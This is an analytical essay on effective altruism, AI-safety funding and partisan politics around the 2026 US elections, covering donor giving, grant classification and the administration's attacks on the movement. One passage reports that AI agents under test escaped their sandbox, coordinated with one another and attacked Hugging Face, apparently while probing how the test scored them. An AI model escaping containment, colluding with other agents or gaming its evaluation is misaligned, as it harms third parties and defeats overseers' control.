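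Leicht proposes a portfolio of groups that represent a much wider range of donors' and experts' views. For example, one group might accept federal preemption in exchange for strict rules on the most advanced models, while another opposed it. Some would be built to work with Republican presidential candidates and others with Democratic ones. If one strategy failed or one party lost power, the other groups would remain. Oliver Habryka has made a similar complaint about the shortage of conservative groups.

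The 2026 elections support part of the argument. Spending against Bores prompted more than $19 million in support for him, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* suggested that huge sums from technology donors may have energized the opposition in other races. But these examples mostly show a backlash against the industry's money. There is less evidence of a backlash against safety money, mainly the attacks on Bores as Anthropic's candidate.

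Funding more groups might not reduce suspicion either. Nirit Weiss-Blatt already counts hundreds of organizations with shared donors as one top-down movement, and twenty new groups funded by the same Anthropic employees could look worse than two. More groups would probably help only if they disclosed their donors and really disagreed with one another, in which case some of their spending would cancel out.

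The companies' stock listings will determine when employees can easily spend most of their wealth on elections. Employees of a private company can sell shares only when the company or a buyer arranges it. When Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) appeared in late September, Anthropic and OpenAI were each valued at close to $1 trillion, and neither had listed. Anthropic's staff therefore made their 2026 donations before most of their wealth was easy to spend. Anthropic has since gone public, as WFTV reported, but many employees cannot sell most of their shares until spring, still well before the 2028 presidential primaries.

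According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expected in September, before Anthropic's listing, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies went public. This projection covers giving of every kind, and money donated to charities can't go to candidates. Political spending will depend more on what people do with the wealth they keep. An Anthropic co-founder who kept $4 billion and put 5 percent of it into elections would spend $200 million, more than both AI networks together reported spending in 2026.

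## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in 2026

In September 2026, about seven weeks before the midterm elections, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Officials blamed the movement for the warnings about AI coming from inside the leading companies all summer. David Sacks had made a similar accusation in 2025, but now the Pentagon and people close to the president were making it too.

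### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The hostility began with a contract dispute early in the year. Pentagon officials wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, though an appeals court in Washington later let a related order stand while it considered the case.

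During the February dispute, Hegseth accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes the remark next to attacks from September, but Hegseth had a different complaint. He objected to a supplier telling the military how it could use a product. People can take either side of that question without having a view on human extinction, and many civil libertarians with no interest in effective altruism would also refuse to help with mass surveillance.

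### From the Hugging Face attack to the White House memo

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The Stanford Review reports that two members of Congress from California introduced bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's part became public. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended FRONTIER Act.

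On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow down the automation of AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the government and American companies to coordinate limits on the speed of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within hours.

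The administration replied early the next week. The X account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. The officer, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organized effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

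A memo about effective altruism was also circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) revealed its contents on 24 September. A Trump political adviser who doesn't work at the White House wrote the memo, though it is usually called a White House memo. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", subjects likely to bother conservative readers. The adviser also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network, and called their family ties to it "The Anthropic knot".

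That exaggerates Dario Amodei's role. He advised Open Philanthropy on AI and once lived with Holden Karnofsky, but other people founded the movement's main organizations. He says he isn't a member, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired*, "I don't identify with that terminology." They can choose their own labels, but they play down how many of Anthropic's early investors and staff came from the movement when they deny the association.

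### The administration's arguments

Much of the campaign was abuse that had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Hegseth called effective altruism "defective altruism", Michael compared it to a death cult, and a senior official told Axios that Amodei was "a little too weird" to meet the president. But the administration and its allies also made four arguments that deserve an answer: that the warnings are alarmist, and that the movement is globalist, acts as a cartel and would help China.

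Trump made the first argument most bluntly, telling Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "the whole thing is a hoax". In a post that Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes, he claimed that the people warning about AI had earlier predicted that climate change would destroy the world. Some forecasts may be exaggerated, but "hoax" is not a fair description of them. OpenAI, which had little reason to invent events that embarrassed it, confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and on 28 September it canceled the release of its latest model after worrying test results. These incidents show that a developer can temporarily lose control of its agents, but they don't show that extinction is likely. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is evidence of what they believe but much weaker evidence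 that they are right.

DataRepublican, a pseudonymous conservative activist who traces nonprofits' funding, made a more careful version of the argument. According to DataRepublican, effective altruists multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do, and they treat extinction as an almost infinite harm. Any chance of extinction above zero then outweighs everything else, and they never have to explain how it would happen. The activist objects that nobody can calculate the value of the far future, so the result is meaningless.

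That is a reasonable objection to some longtermist arguments, but it is wrong about how Open Philanthropy came to work on AI. Karnofsky rejected arguments from tiny probabilities, and his 2016 case for working on AI included an example of how an accident could happen.

The charge of globalism is partly accurate. The memo's author complained that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and a month earlier Pirate Wires' *meet effective altruisms new kingmakers* (2026) had accused it of asking Americans to care less about America. Effective altruists tend to give a stranger abroad the same moral weight as a fellow citizen, and they send a lot of money overseas because a dollar usually achieves more in a poor country. But giving people equal weight is different from preferring foreigners. The complaint fits AI safety especially badly, since a catastrophe that killed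 everyone would kill Americans too.

Shrimp are an even worse example of what the movement's largest funder supports, because Good Ventures stopped funding work on shrimp welfare in 2024. DataRepublican cites research by Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to the movement, in which 32 shrimp have the same "moral weight" as one human. She acknowledges that the researchers do not present these figures as absolute ratios.

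A nationalist has a better reason to object to international controls, which could limit what American companies build. In late September Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that no country or company could manage AI's risks alone, and they supported international safeguards, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). Someone who takes those risks seriously can consistently oppose such safeguards if they want only American voters to make these decisions.

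The word "cartel" came from the Daily Caller, which called the movement "The AI Doomsday Cartel". A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit what they produce, usually to keep prices high. Amodei's proposal resembles one in its effects. If four companies agreed to release a better model once a year instead of every six months, they would spend less on competing and their customers would wait longer, whether the companies acted from fear or greed.

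But cartels normally work in secret, whereas Amodei published his proposal and asked the government to take part. A slowdown limited to the leading companies would also help their rivals catch up. The bigger danger is a government rule that slows every company and is much harder for newcomers to satisfy. Sacks's warning about regulatory capture is therefore a stronger objection to this proposal than to California's SB 53.

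The administration's best argument against a slowdown that only American companies observe is that Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The strength of the Chinese model Kimi K3 suggests that the American lead isn't secure. Anthropic's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips, whereas Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell some there. Critics can argue that those sales also help China.

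### Did effective altruists coordinate the warnings?

DataRepublican and the Stanford Review suggested that the summer's warnings were a planned campaign. DataRepublican announced a map of the whole effective altruist network, and the Review listed personal and financial links between the people involved. Such links can mean that people know each other, that their organizations share donors, or that somebody directs what they do. The warnings would be a single planned campaign only if somebody directed them, although shared donors can affect which groups exist and what they work on.

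| Who was involved | The link to effective altruism | What the link shows |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelight AI Standards, which helped organize the open letter | Its co-leader Page Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025 | Acquaintance |
| Encode AI, which also helped organize the letter | It has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | Shared funding |
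| METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack | Their founders have long been active in the movement, and Coefficient Giving is a major donor to Redwood | Acquaintance and shared funding |
| Jacob Coxon | Encode's general counsel reposted his resignation within 15 minutes | Probably advance notice |

Some of the Review's other links are weaker than they look. It mentions Longview's money from the FTX Future Fund, but Hedley joined Longview more than a year after FTX collapsed. It states that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded but does not run. The Review lists Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, partly because he worked with the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder is better known for promoting technological progress than for effective altruism. Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation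 of why they would help AI company employees organize a letter.

The Review also reports that Anthropic is among the top sources of campaign money for both Lieu and Obernolte. Donations may have helped the company get their attention, but it is unlikely to control either of them. Lieu had complained in 2023 about technology-funded groups that pressed him to act on future dangers, and leading AI safety groups had rejected Obernolte's compromise bill with Lori Trahan.

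METR and Redwood, which investigated the attack, had friends and donors in common with people who wanted a slowdown, and readers should know that. But OpenAI published its own report on the same day and accepted that its agents were responsible, so the central facts don't depend on the two groups' independence. METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them, which is a less alarming explanation than others it could have given.

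Coxon's resignation is the best evidence of planning. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his post appeared. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Encode's lawyer and Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI catastrophe, were among the first three people to repost him. Someone had evidently prepared the announcement and probably told allies about it. This is ordinary publicity for a whistleblower, but the post was less spontaneous than it may have seemed to the millions who saw it.

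That falls well short of showing a campaign that ran from July to September. Nobody has produced a message or grant agreement showing that Encode, Coefficient Giving or Anthropic told Coxon to resign, or that he and Amodei planned their statements together. Coxon attacked Anthropic along with OpenAI, which would be strange for Anthropic to arrange. Altman and Musk are bitter rivals, and they had their own reasons to endorse Amodei's essay.

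Acquaintance is particularly weak evidence of affiliation in such a small industry. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* mentions that the philosopher William MacAskill reportedly put Bankman-Fried in touch with Musk, who later endorsed Trump. Someone could use that introduction to place Musk, and through him Trump, in Bankman-Fried's network.

The evidence therefore supports the more modest claim that several groups with overlapping donors wanted the government to slow AI development and used a real incident to argue for it. Encode was involved in both the letter and the first minutes of Coxon's publicity, so some coordination is likely. The Future of Life Institute's grant for "messaging cohesion", which Nirit Weiss-Blatt uncovered, is better evidence of paid coordination than anything in the Review's article, but it concerned a different group.

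The other side may have coordinated more directly. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* describes an investigation by the Midas Project, a watchdog that itself works on AI safety. The investigation found more than 80 right-wing influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles that defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts carried no sign of sponsorship. The campaigns had links to the industry's super PAC network and to a group associated with Sacks, though the investigators found no conclusive link to Nvidia. Paying for a particular post is clearly a form of direction, but the investigators inferred much of the paid activity from shared web links.

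### Replies from effective altruists and criticism from the left

Peter Singer, whose 1972 argument inspired the movement, at first thought the Pentagon's post was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asks how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He cites GiveWell's estimate that donors have directed more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, and that this money will save over 340,000 lives. He points out that the computer scientist Alan Turing warned about machines overtaking people in the 1950s, long before effective altruism existed. The number of lives saved is a good reply to people who mock the movement's charity, but it isn't evidence about whether slowing AI is wise.

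Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP article from November, he said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that it should explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity and thought the movement was growing again after the difficult years following FTX. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that effective altruism had no leader, even if that sometimes meant nobody told its story. Having no leader makes a centrally directed campaign less likely, but a few large donors can still have a lot of influence over a leaderless movement.

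*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an *Economist* editorial that appeared in Hindustan Times, called the movement admirable but dangerous. It found the charges of fanaticism too crude and credited effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress, but thought they had probably sped up that progress by helping to start competing companies. It also warned that people who calculate the good of billions can lose sight of the individual, and that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI. A small group of people could pursue a single mistaken goal, just as effective altruists fear a machine might.

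Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer and a Trump ally, made this criticism more harshly when he compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He argued that in both, a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of the future and restricts everyone else for their own good. This is a serious objection to a private agreement among AI companies, but a much weaker one to people who ask Congress for a law, because they have to persuade elected politicians who can refuse.

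The left didn't support the movement when Trump attacked it. The New Republic argued that effective altruism gives the very rich a moral excuse to accumulate money and power, though it acknowledged that many effective altruists fund worthwhile projects. It imagined a program that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. An effective altruist, it argued, might conclude that the program was immoral because the same money could save as many as eight lives a week if spent on malaria nets.

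The figure of eight lives assumes that each net costs $2 and that 600 nets save one life. GiveWell's totals, as Singer reports them, imply about $7,600 per life, so the weekly cost would save one or two. This doesn't change the moral question, which people who think a community has special duties to its own members will answer differently from Singer. Their view is close to the memo's complaint about "foreigners over citizens", though *The New Republic* defended former prisoners and the memo defended the nation.

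Jacob Davis made a more specific complaint about money on 23 November, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). He found that nearly $490 million (58 percent) of about $840 million in grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI, while about $150 million (18 percent) went to global health and development. He argued that AI safety fails the movement's own tests because it is neither neglected, since Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, nor tractable, since nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe. In his view, the grants mainly fund conferences and fellowships for a privileged community of researchers.

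Davis is right about the direction of spending in 2025, but his figures are incomplete and fall short of the total Coefficient Giving reported for the year. Its larger commitment to GiveWell's recommendations will probably make spending in 2026 look very different. Anthropic's market value is also weak evidence about whether AI safety is neglected, since investors are paying for expected profits and only part of the company's budget goes to safety. Davis's better point is that some safety research makes AI more useful and so speeds up the race. For example, training with human feedback made chatbots more obedient and much easier to sell.

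### What the government did

The campaign led to decisions about who would oversee AI companies. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, providing for internal controls and outside auditors. Days later he appointed Sacks and Michael to a new Super Intelligence Force. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, which summarizes a *Washington Post* report of 6 October, describes how Trump's allies accepted some of the safety advocates' ideas while pushing the advocates aside.

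The dispute centered on METR. Sacks wrote in September that it was too close to Anthropic to count as independent, and he later argued on his podcast that professional auditors, not nonprofits, should do the evaluations. Soon after his post, Anthropic announced that it would set up an outside evaluation team with Accenture, a large consulting firm. Sacks's concern about METR is fair, given the personal ties between METR and Anthropic. But a consulting firm that hopes for more business from an AI company also has a conflict of interest, and it probably has less experience testing advanced models.

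The administration was less united than it appeared from its posts. In May, Sacks had persuaded Trump to scrap an order that would have required a longer government review of AI models. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that this upset the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worried about AI-led cyberattacks on banks.

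Trump's supporters were divided as well. More than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces the group behind the letter, Humans First, to effective altruists. The article quotes a claim that the movement hires Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". That may be true of some lobbyists, but Bannon has his own large audience and little need for the movement's money. If effective altruists did help start the group, they drew on distrust of the AI industry that already existed among conservatives.

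Press accounts of the campaign don't mention any official inquiry that names Coefficient Giving. A letter from House members on 22 September concerned other groups. This is limited evidence, because committees and agencies don't always announce an inquiry when it starts. Fox News attacked the funder's old criminal justice grants, including $4.44 million to JustLeadershipUSA, a group that compares the justice system to slavery. Fox also listed a grant to the Free Migration Project and quoted that group's 2026 call to abolish ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But the funder says it stopped such grants in 2021.

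### Public opinion after the attacks

The campaign doesn't appear to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a September Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. David Shor's polling, published in October, had a similar result, and the November exit poll also found most voters pessimistic about AI.

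The three polls used different questions, so they can't show a trend. The Politico poll also came too soon to measure much of the campaign's effect, and public concern might have been higher still without the attacks. None of the polls included a question about effective altruism, so they don't show whether voters who want AI rules would trust the movement that has spent a decade asking for them. Brad Carson, whose super PAC network supports AI safeguards, said after the attacks that public opinion was on his side. He has an interest in saying so, but the poll results on regulation are mostly consistent with his claim.

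## What surveys, grants and donations show about party leaning

Most accusations of bias rely on a single fellow, donor or bill. Surveys and campaign finance records allow a broader check, although they cover some meanings of "partisan" much better than others. Effective altruists lean heavily left, and the funder's main donors give heavily to Democrats. The grants look Democratic or neutral depending on how the recipients are classified. The movement has worked with both parties and with industry. There is much less evidence about its reputation or about how Republican and Democratic voters differ on AI.

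### How effective altruists describe their politics

In a 2024 survey of 2,078 effective altruists, 70 percent placed themselves on the left or center left and 4.5 percent on the right or center right, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Another 11.9 percent chose the center and 7.3 percent called themselves libertarian. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, found a ratio of about 26 to 1 among 3,567 respondents, with 76.6 percent on the left or center left and 2.9 percent on the right or center right.

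The narrower gap doesn't mean that conservatives were joining in large numbers. The 2024 survey had about 40 percent fewer respondents than the 2022 survey, so it included roughly 300 fewer people on the center left even though their share had grown. Among respondents matched across the two surveys, 27 percent of the 228 who had called themselves left in 2022 chose center left in 2024, and 11 percent of the 292 who had been on the center left moved to the center.

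They couldn't trace 85 percent of the respondents who had been on the right or center right in 2022 (67 of 79), compared with about three quarters of those on the left and in the center. Some may have left the movement, but others may have skipped the survey or used a different email address. The remaining 12 conservatives were too few to show how conservatives' views change after they join.

Nobody knows the movement's true makeup, so the researchers can't tell how representative their sample is. They suspect less involved people are less likely to respond. But response bias would have to be extreme to explain the whole imbalance between left and right. If people on the right were half as likely to respond as people on the left, the true ratio of left to right in 2024 would still be about 8 to 1.

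The survey is also international and asks about left and right, not about parties, and "left" can mean something different in Sweden than in Texas. Still, in each of the countries with the most effective altruists, at least about 35 percent of respondents chose "left" rather than "center left", so differences between countries probably don't explain much.

In the discussion under the 2022 results, members disagreed about what caused the political imbalance. One, who described himself as a center-right libertarian, argued that effective altruists would treat an equally large imbalance in race or sex as a sign of discrimination. Another thought the movement mainly attracts educated city professionals who call themselves "left" to show they belong, and that most of them actually believe in a technocratic liberalism that moderate Republicans used to share. A third pointed out that an imbalance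 can continue without discrimination, because many people avoid groups where few people are like them.

A member of the survey team suggested that conservatives might simply hear about the movement less often. An earlier survey had found that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of it. That difference can explain only a small part of the imbalance, because it would produce a ratio of about 2 to 1 if both groups were equally interested.

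Some explanations also fit AI safety less well than other causes. People on the left may care more about strangers abroad, which would help explain who donates to global health charities. But as one member noted, an AI catastrophe would harm a conservative's family and country as much as anyone else's, and religious conservatives may be especially suspicious of AI and large technology companies.

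The survey has no comparison group, so it can't show whether effective altruists are further left than university or foundation staff. That comparison matters because the movement recruits similar people. Almost 30 percent of respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

Donations by Google employees are a rough indicator of technology workers' party leaning. Transformer's election tracker lists $274,451 that they gave to candidates in races where AI was an issue. About 93 percent went to Democrats, and nearly all the rest went to Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican. But more than 70 percent went to three Democrats who had written AI laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Manny Rutinel. The donations may therefore reflect which politicians work on AI as much as the employees' general politics.

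The survey also isn't a poll of Coefficient Giving's staff or grantees, and even among highly involved respondents, only 12.8 percent were pursuing careers in government and policy. For AI governance, the best evidence is still Luke Muehlhauser's statement that most people in the field are left of center. He knew the field well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its lean.

### Moskovitz's and Tuna's donations

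Until 2016, Dustin Moskovitz had given only about $10,000 to political candidates. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks nonprofits, reports that all of it went to Sean Eldridge, a Democratic congressional candidate married to Moskovitz's fellow Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes.

In September 2016 Moskovitz promised $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump. The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Pledges $20M to Help Beat Donald Trump* quotes his explanation that he and Cari Tuna had never endorsed a candidate before. They had always voted for the Democratic nominee but considered themselves independent thinkers, and he wanted "two strong parties that challenge each other's thinking". He presented the donation as a response to an unusual election, but the couple kept giving large sums to Democrats afterward:

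| Election cycle | Donor | Reported amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The couple | More than $24M | Hillary Clinton and other Democrats |
| 2018 | The couple | $7.7M | Democrats |
| 2020 | Moskovitz | Almost $46M | Future Forward, a Democratic super PAC |
| 2024 | Moskovitz | $50.7M | Mainly Democrats and liberal groups |

These amounts add up to at least $128 million. The total is probably higher, because the 2020 figure covers a single committee and the table leaves out 2022 and 2026. The sources also cover slightly different things. For 2016, Inside Philanthropy's *Nine Wealthy Donors Who Were Major Players in the Most Expensive Election* (2020) covers the couple's spending to elect Clinton and support Democrats, while InfluenceWatch lists $18.5 million from Moskovitz and $7.9 million from Tuna for political causes generally. The 2018 total comes from Business Insider.

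Moskovitz's giving is unusually one-sided for his industry. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, classed him as "solidly Democratic/liberal", according to Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* (2025). Leaders of big technology companies tend to spread their donations across the political spectrum, Fortune (2024) observed.

Moskovitz was the ninth-largest political donor of 2024 and the second-largest to Democrats, behind Michael Bloomberg, according to Meyers in *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*. The top seven donors all supported Republicans, and Musk gave nearly six times as much as Moskovitz.

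### What the donations imply about the grants

The donations show that Moskovitz and Tuna want Democrats to govern, but what that means for the AI grants is less clear. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, a year and a half before the couple's first large political gift, so they probably did not take up the cause to help the Democratic Party.

Other important donors to AI safety have supported Republicans. Campos and Schiff identify Peter Thiel, an investor who backed Trump in 2016, as the lead donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute when it was one of the few groups working on AI safety. Musk was a major early donor to the Future of Life Institute. Their funding did not make AI safety a right-wing field, which suggests that a donor's party does not determine a field's politics.

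People don't usually judge charities by their donors' politics. The Chronicle of Philanthropy ranked the investor Ken Griffin first among philanthropists in political giving for the 2024 elections, with more than $75 million to elect Republicans. He has also given for many years to Harvard and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, and hardly anyone would call either a Republican organization. But a donor's politics are more relevant to an AI policy group, because it tries to change what the government does, while a cancer center mostly treats patients.

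The couple's political giving and Open Philanthropy's grants overlapped most clearly in criminal justice. In 2017 and 2018 Tuna gave more than $1.8 million to Real Justice PAC, which supports progressive prosecutors, and $200,000 to Color of Change, a racial justice group. InfluenceWatch lists both among the groups that Open Philanthropy had supported by October 2020. In June 2020 Chloe Cockburn, the program officer for criminal justice, publicly recommended 25 left-leaning organizations to donors. Open Philanthropy had funded 12 of them.

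The overlap is good evidence that the donors' politics and the grants sometimes align. It doesn't show which caused the other, because Tuna may have learned about these groups from Open Philanthropy's staff. It also doesn't show that the same thing happened in AI.

One reported meeting connects Moskovitz's political giving to AI. While Joe Biden was running for re-election, Moskovitz reportedly met him, nominally to discuss AI safety. Soon afterward, he and his wife gave at least $929,000 to Biden's campaign. There is no evidence that Moskovitz asked for a particular policy or that the meeting changed one. But few AI researchers could get such a meeting, and a Republican who heard about it would have reason to doubt that the donors keep AI safety separate from their support for Democrats.

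Moskovitz donated $50.7 million for the 2024 elections, more than the $46 million that Open Philanthropy directed to technical AI safety research that year. A politician could easily know him better as a Democratic donor than as a funder of research.

Good Ventures set a limit on funding right-of-center AI advocacy and later loosened it. That limit is more direct evidence about the grants than anything in the donation records.

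### Classifying the grants by three rules

InfluenceWatch calls Coefficient Giving "left-of-center" but says that most of its recipients tend to be nonpartisan. By September 2020, Coefficient Giving and its affiliates had made 998 grants worth $1.17 billion. Criminal justice reform, a mostly left-leaning field, received almost a third of the grants (322) but only 11 percent of the money ($128 million).

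AI policy grants are harder to classify by party. An AI model's classification of the 2024 grants was wrong partly because the model didn't apply a consistent rule, but carefully chosen rules can also give very different answers. A grant could reasonably be classified by how the recipient describes itself, by its leader's political career, or by which party supports the policies it promotes.

The table applies them to four of the best-known recipients. The amounts are Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET until 2021, its 2023 grant to RAND for AI, Good Ventures' grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, and Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and 2023.

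| Recipient | Amount | Self-description | Leader's career | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $102M | Neither party | Democratic | Both parties |
| RAND | $5.5M | Neither party | Democratic | Democratic |
| Horizon | $11.8M | Neither party | Neither party | None promoted |
| Center for AI Safety | $10M | Neither party | Neither party | Democratic |

Jason Matheny led CSET at its launch, then worked in Biden's White House, and later led RAND when it got the AI grant, so both groups count as Democratic under the second rule. The third rule classifies groups by their best-known proposal. CSET's was chip export controls, which both parties supported, and RAND's was the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that only two Republicans supported in the final Assembly vote.

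The share of money that went to Democratic-leaning recipients therefore depends almost entirely on the rule:

| Rule | Recipients that lean Democratic | Share of the $129M |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Leader's career | 2 of 4 | 83% |
| Policies | 2 of 4 | 12% |

The self-description rule is nearly useless, because every charity has a legal reason to call itself nonpartisan. The second result depends heavily on one man, Matheny, who held appointed rather than elected posts and had earlier run an intelligence research agency, which isn't a party job. The share would fall from 83 percent to zero if only elected politicians and party officials counted as having a party career.

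The result for policies is almost as fragile, because only two recipients lean Democratic on policy and both classifications are doubtful. In May, most Republicans in the California Senate voted for an earlier version of SB 1047 or didn't vote, so someone who used that vote could classify the Center for AI Safety's policy as bipartisan. RAND's classification is doubtful because Trump revoked Biden's whole executive order, not just the reporting requirement.

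None of the four recipients leans Republican under any rule. That fits Oliver Habryka's complaint that the funder avoided conservative groups working on AI, but four well-known recipients aren't a fair sample. They received most of this money before 2024, and CSET alone received 79 percent of it. The two Coefficient Giving funds that cover AI listed 226 public grants in 2025 alone.

A better test would use Coefficient Giving's dozen largest grants for American AI policy in 2024 and 2025. Two people with different politics could agree on what counts as a party career and which vote to use for each policy, then classify the grants separately. They would also need to classify other foundations' policy grants in the same way. If most think tank leaders with government experience had served under Democrats, for example, a similar pattern among Coefficient Giving's recipients would be weak evidence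 of its preferences.

Even that test would leave out much of the money. Campos and Schiff describe a field that from early on treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem for researchers, and dividing technical grants by party would make little sense. For example, a grant to study how a language model represents facts has no obvious party leaning, whoever receives it.

### Allies and reputation

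Campos and Schiff found that the AI safety field built unusually strong ties with AI companies and largely failed to form coalitions with AI ethics researchers, although they thought the ethics researchers' goals made them much more natural allies. This is almost the opposite of what one would expect from the members' politics, which would have led AI safety groups to work most closely with the left. Their ties to companies might make these groups reluctant to support measures that companies would consider hostile, which is a reason for the left to distrust them.

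In Washington, the groups have mostly worked with whoever was in power, and Horizon's placements shifted toward Republican offices once Republicans controlled Congress. The placements are weaker evidence of the funder's preferences, because both the fellow and the office must agree to each one.

Reputation is much harder to measure because it depends on who is asked. Forlini uses the 70 percent figure to explain why the movement is in some ways a textbook political target for Trump, and credits the survey to the Effective Altruism Forum, which only published the results. The respondents included people who mainly donate to malaria charities, so the figure does not prove that the movement's AI policies are left-wing, though some readers will take it that way.

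To measure the movement's reputation properly, a pollster would have to ask Republicans and Democrats what they think of it. The pollster could also show people the same AI safety proposal with and without its sponsor's name. If Republican support fell when the name appeared, that would show that the reputation itself was reducing support. Similarly, the survey team proposed describing effective altruism in general in different ways to see whether conservatives became more interested.

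### What voters of each party think

A policy with a left-leaning sponsor can still be popular on the right. Forlini cites a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That figure combines people of all parties, but it is high enough to limit how partisan the worry can be.

If Democrats make up half of the respondents and all of them saw at least a moderate risk, 26 percent of the other respondents would have to see one too for the total to reach 63 percent. If a more realistic 75 percent of Democrats did, the share among the rest would have to be 51 percent. The fear must be common outside the Democratic Party, though we can't tell from these figures how it divides between Republicans and independents. "Moderate" is also vague, since one person might use it for a 2 percent chance of extinction and another for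 30 percent.

People who worry about AI don't always support regulating it. Someone who fears both AI and the federal government may oppose a new agency that approves models. The most relevant poll on a specific law is still the jointly designed one on SB 1047. Voters of both parties strongly supported the bill in that poll, though nearly all the legislators who voted for the final version were Democrats.

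That poll dates from 2024 and covers one state. Since then, Trump has called the warnings a hoax, and Democrats have campaigned against the AI industry. Republican voters may have followed their president, or they may have become more worried along with everyone else. Only polls that ask the same question over time and report the answers by party can show which happened.
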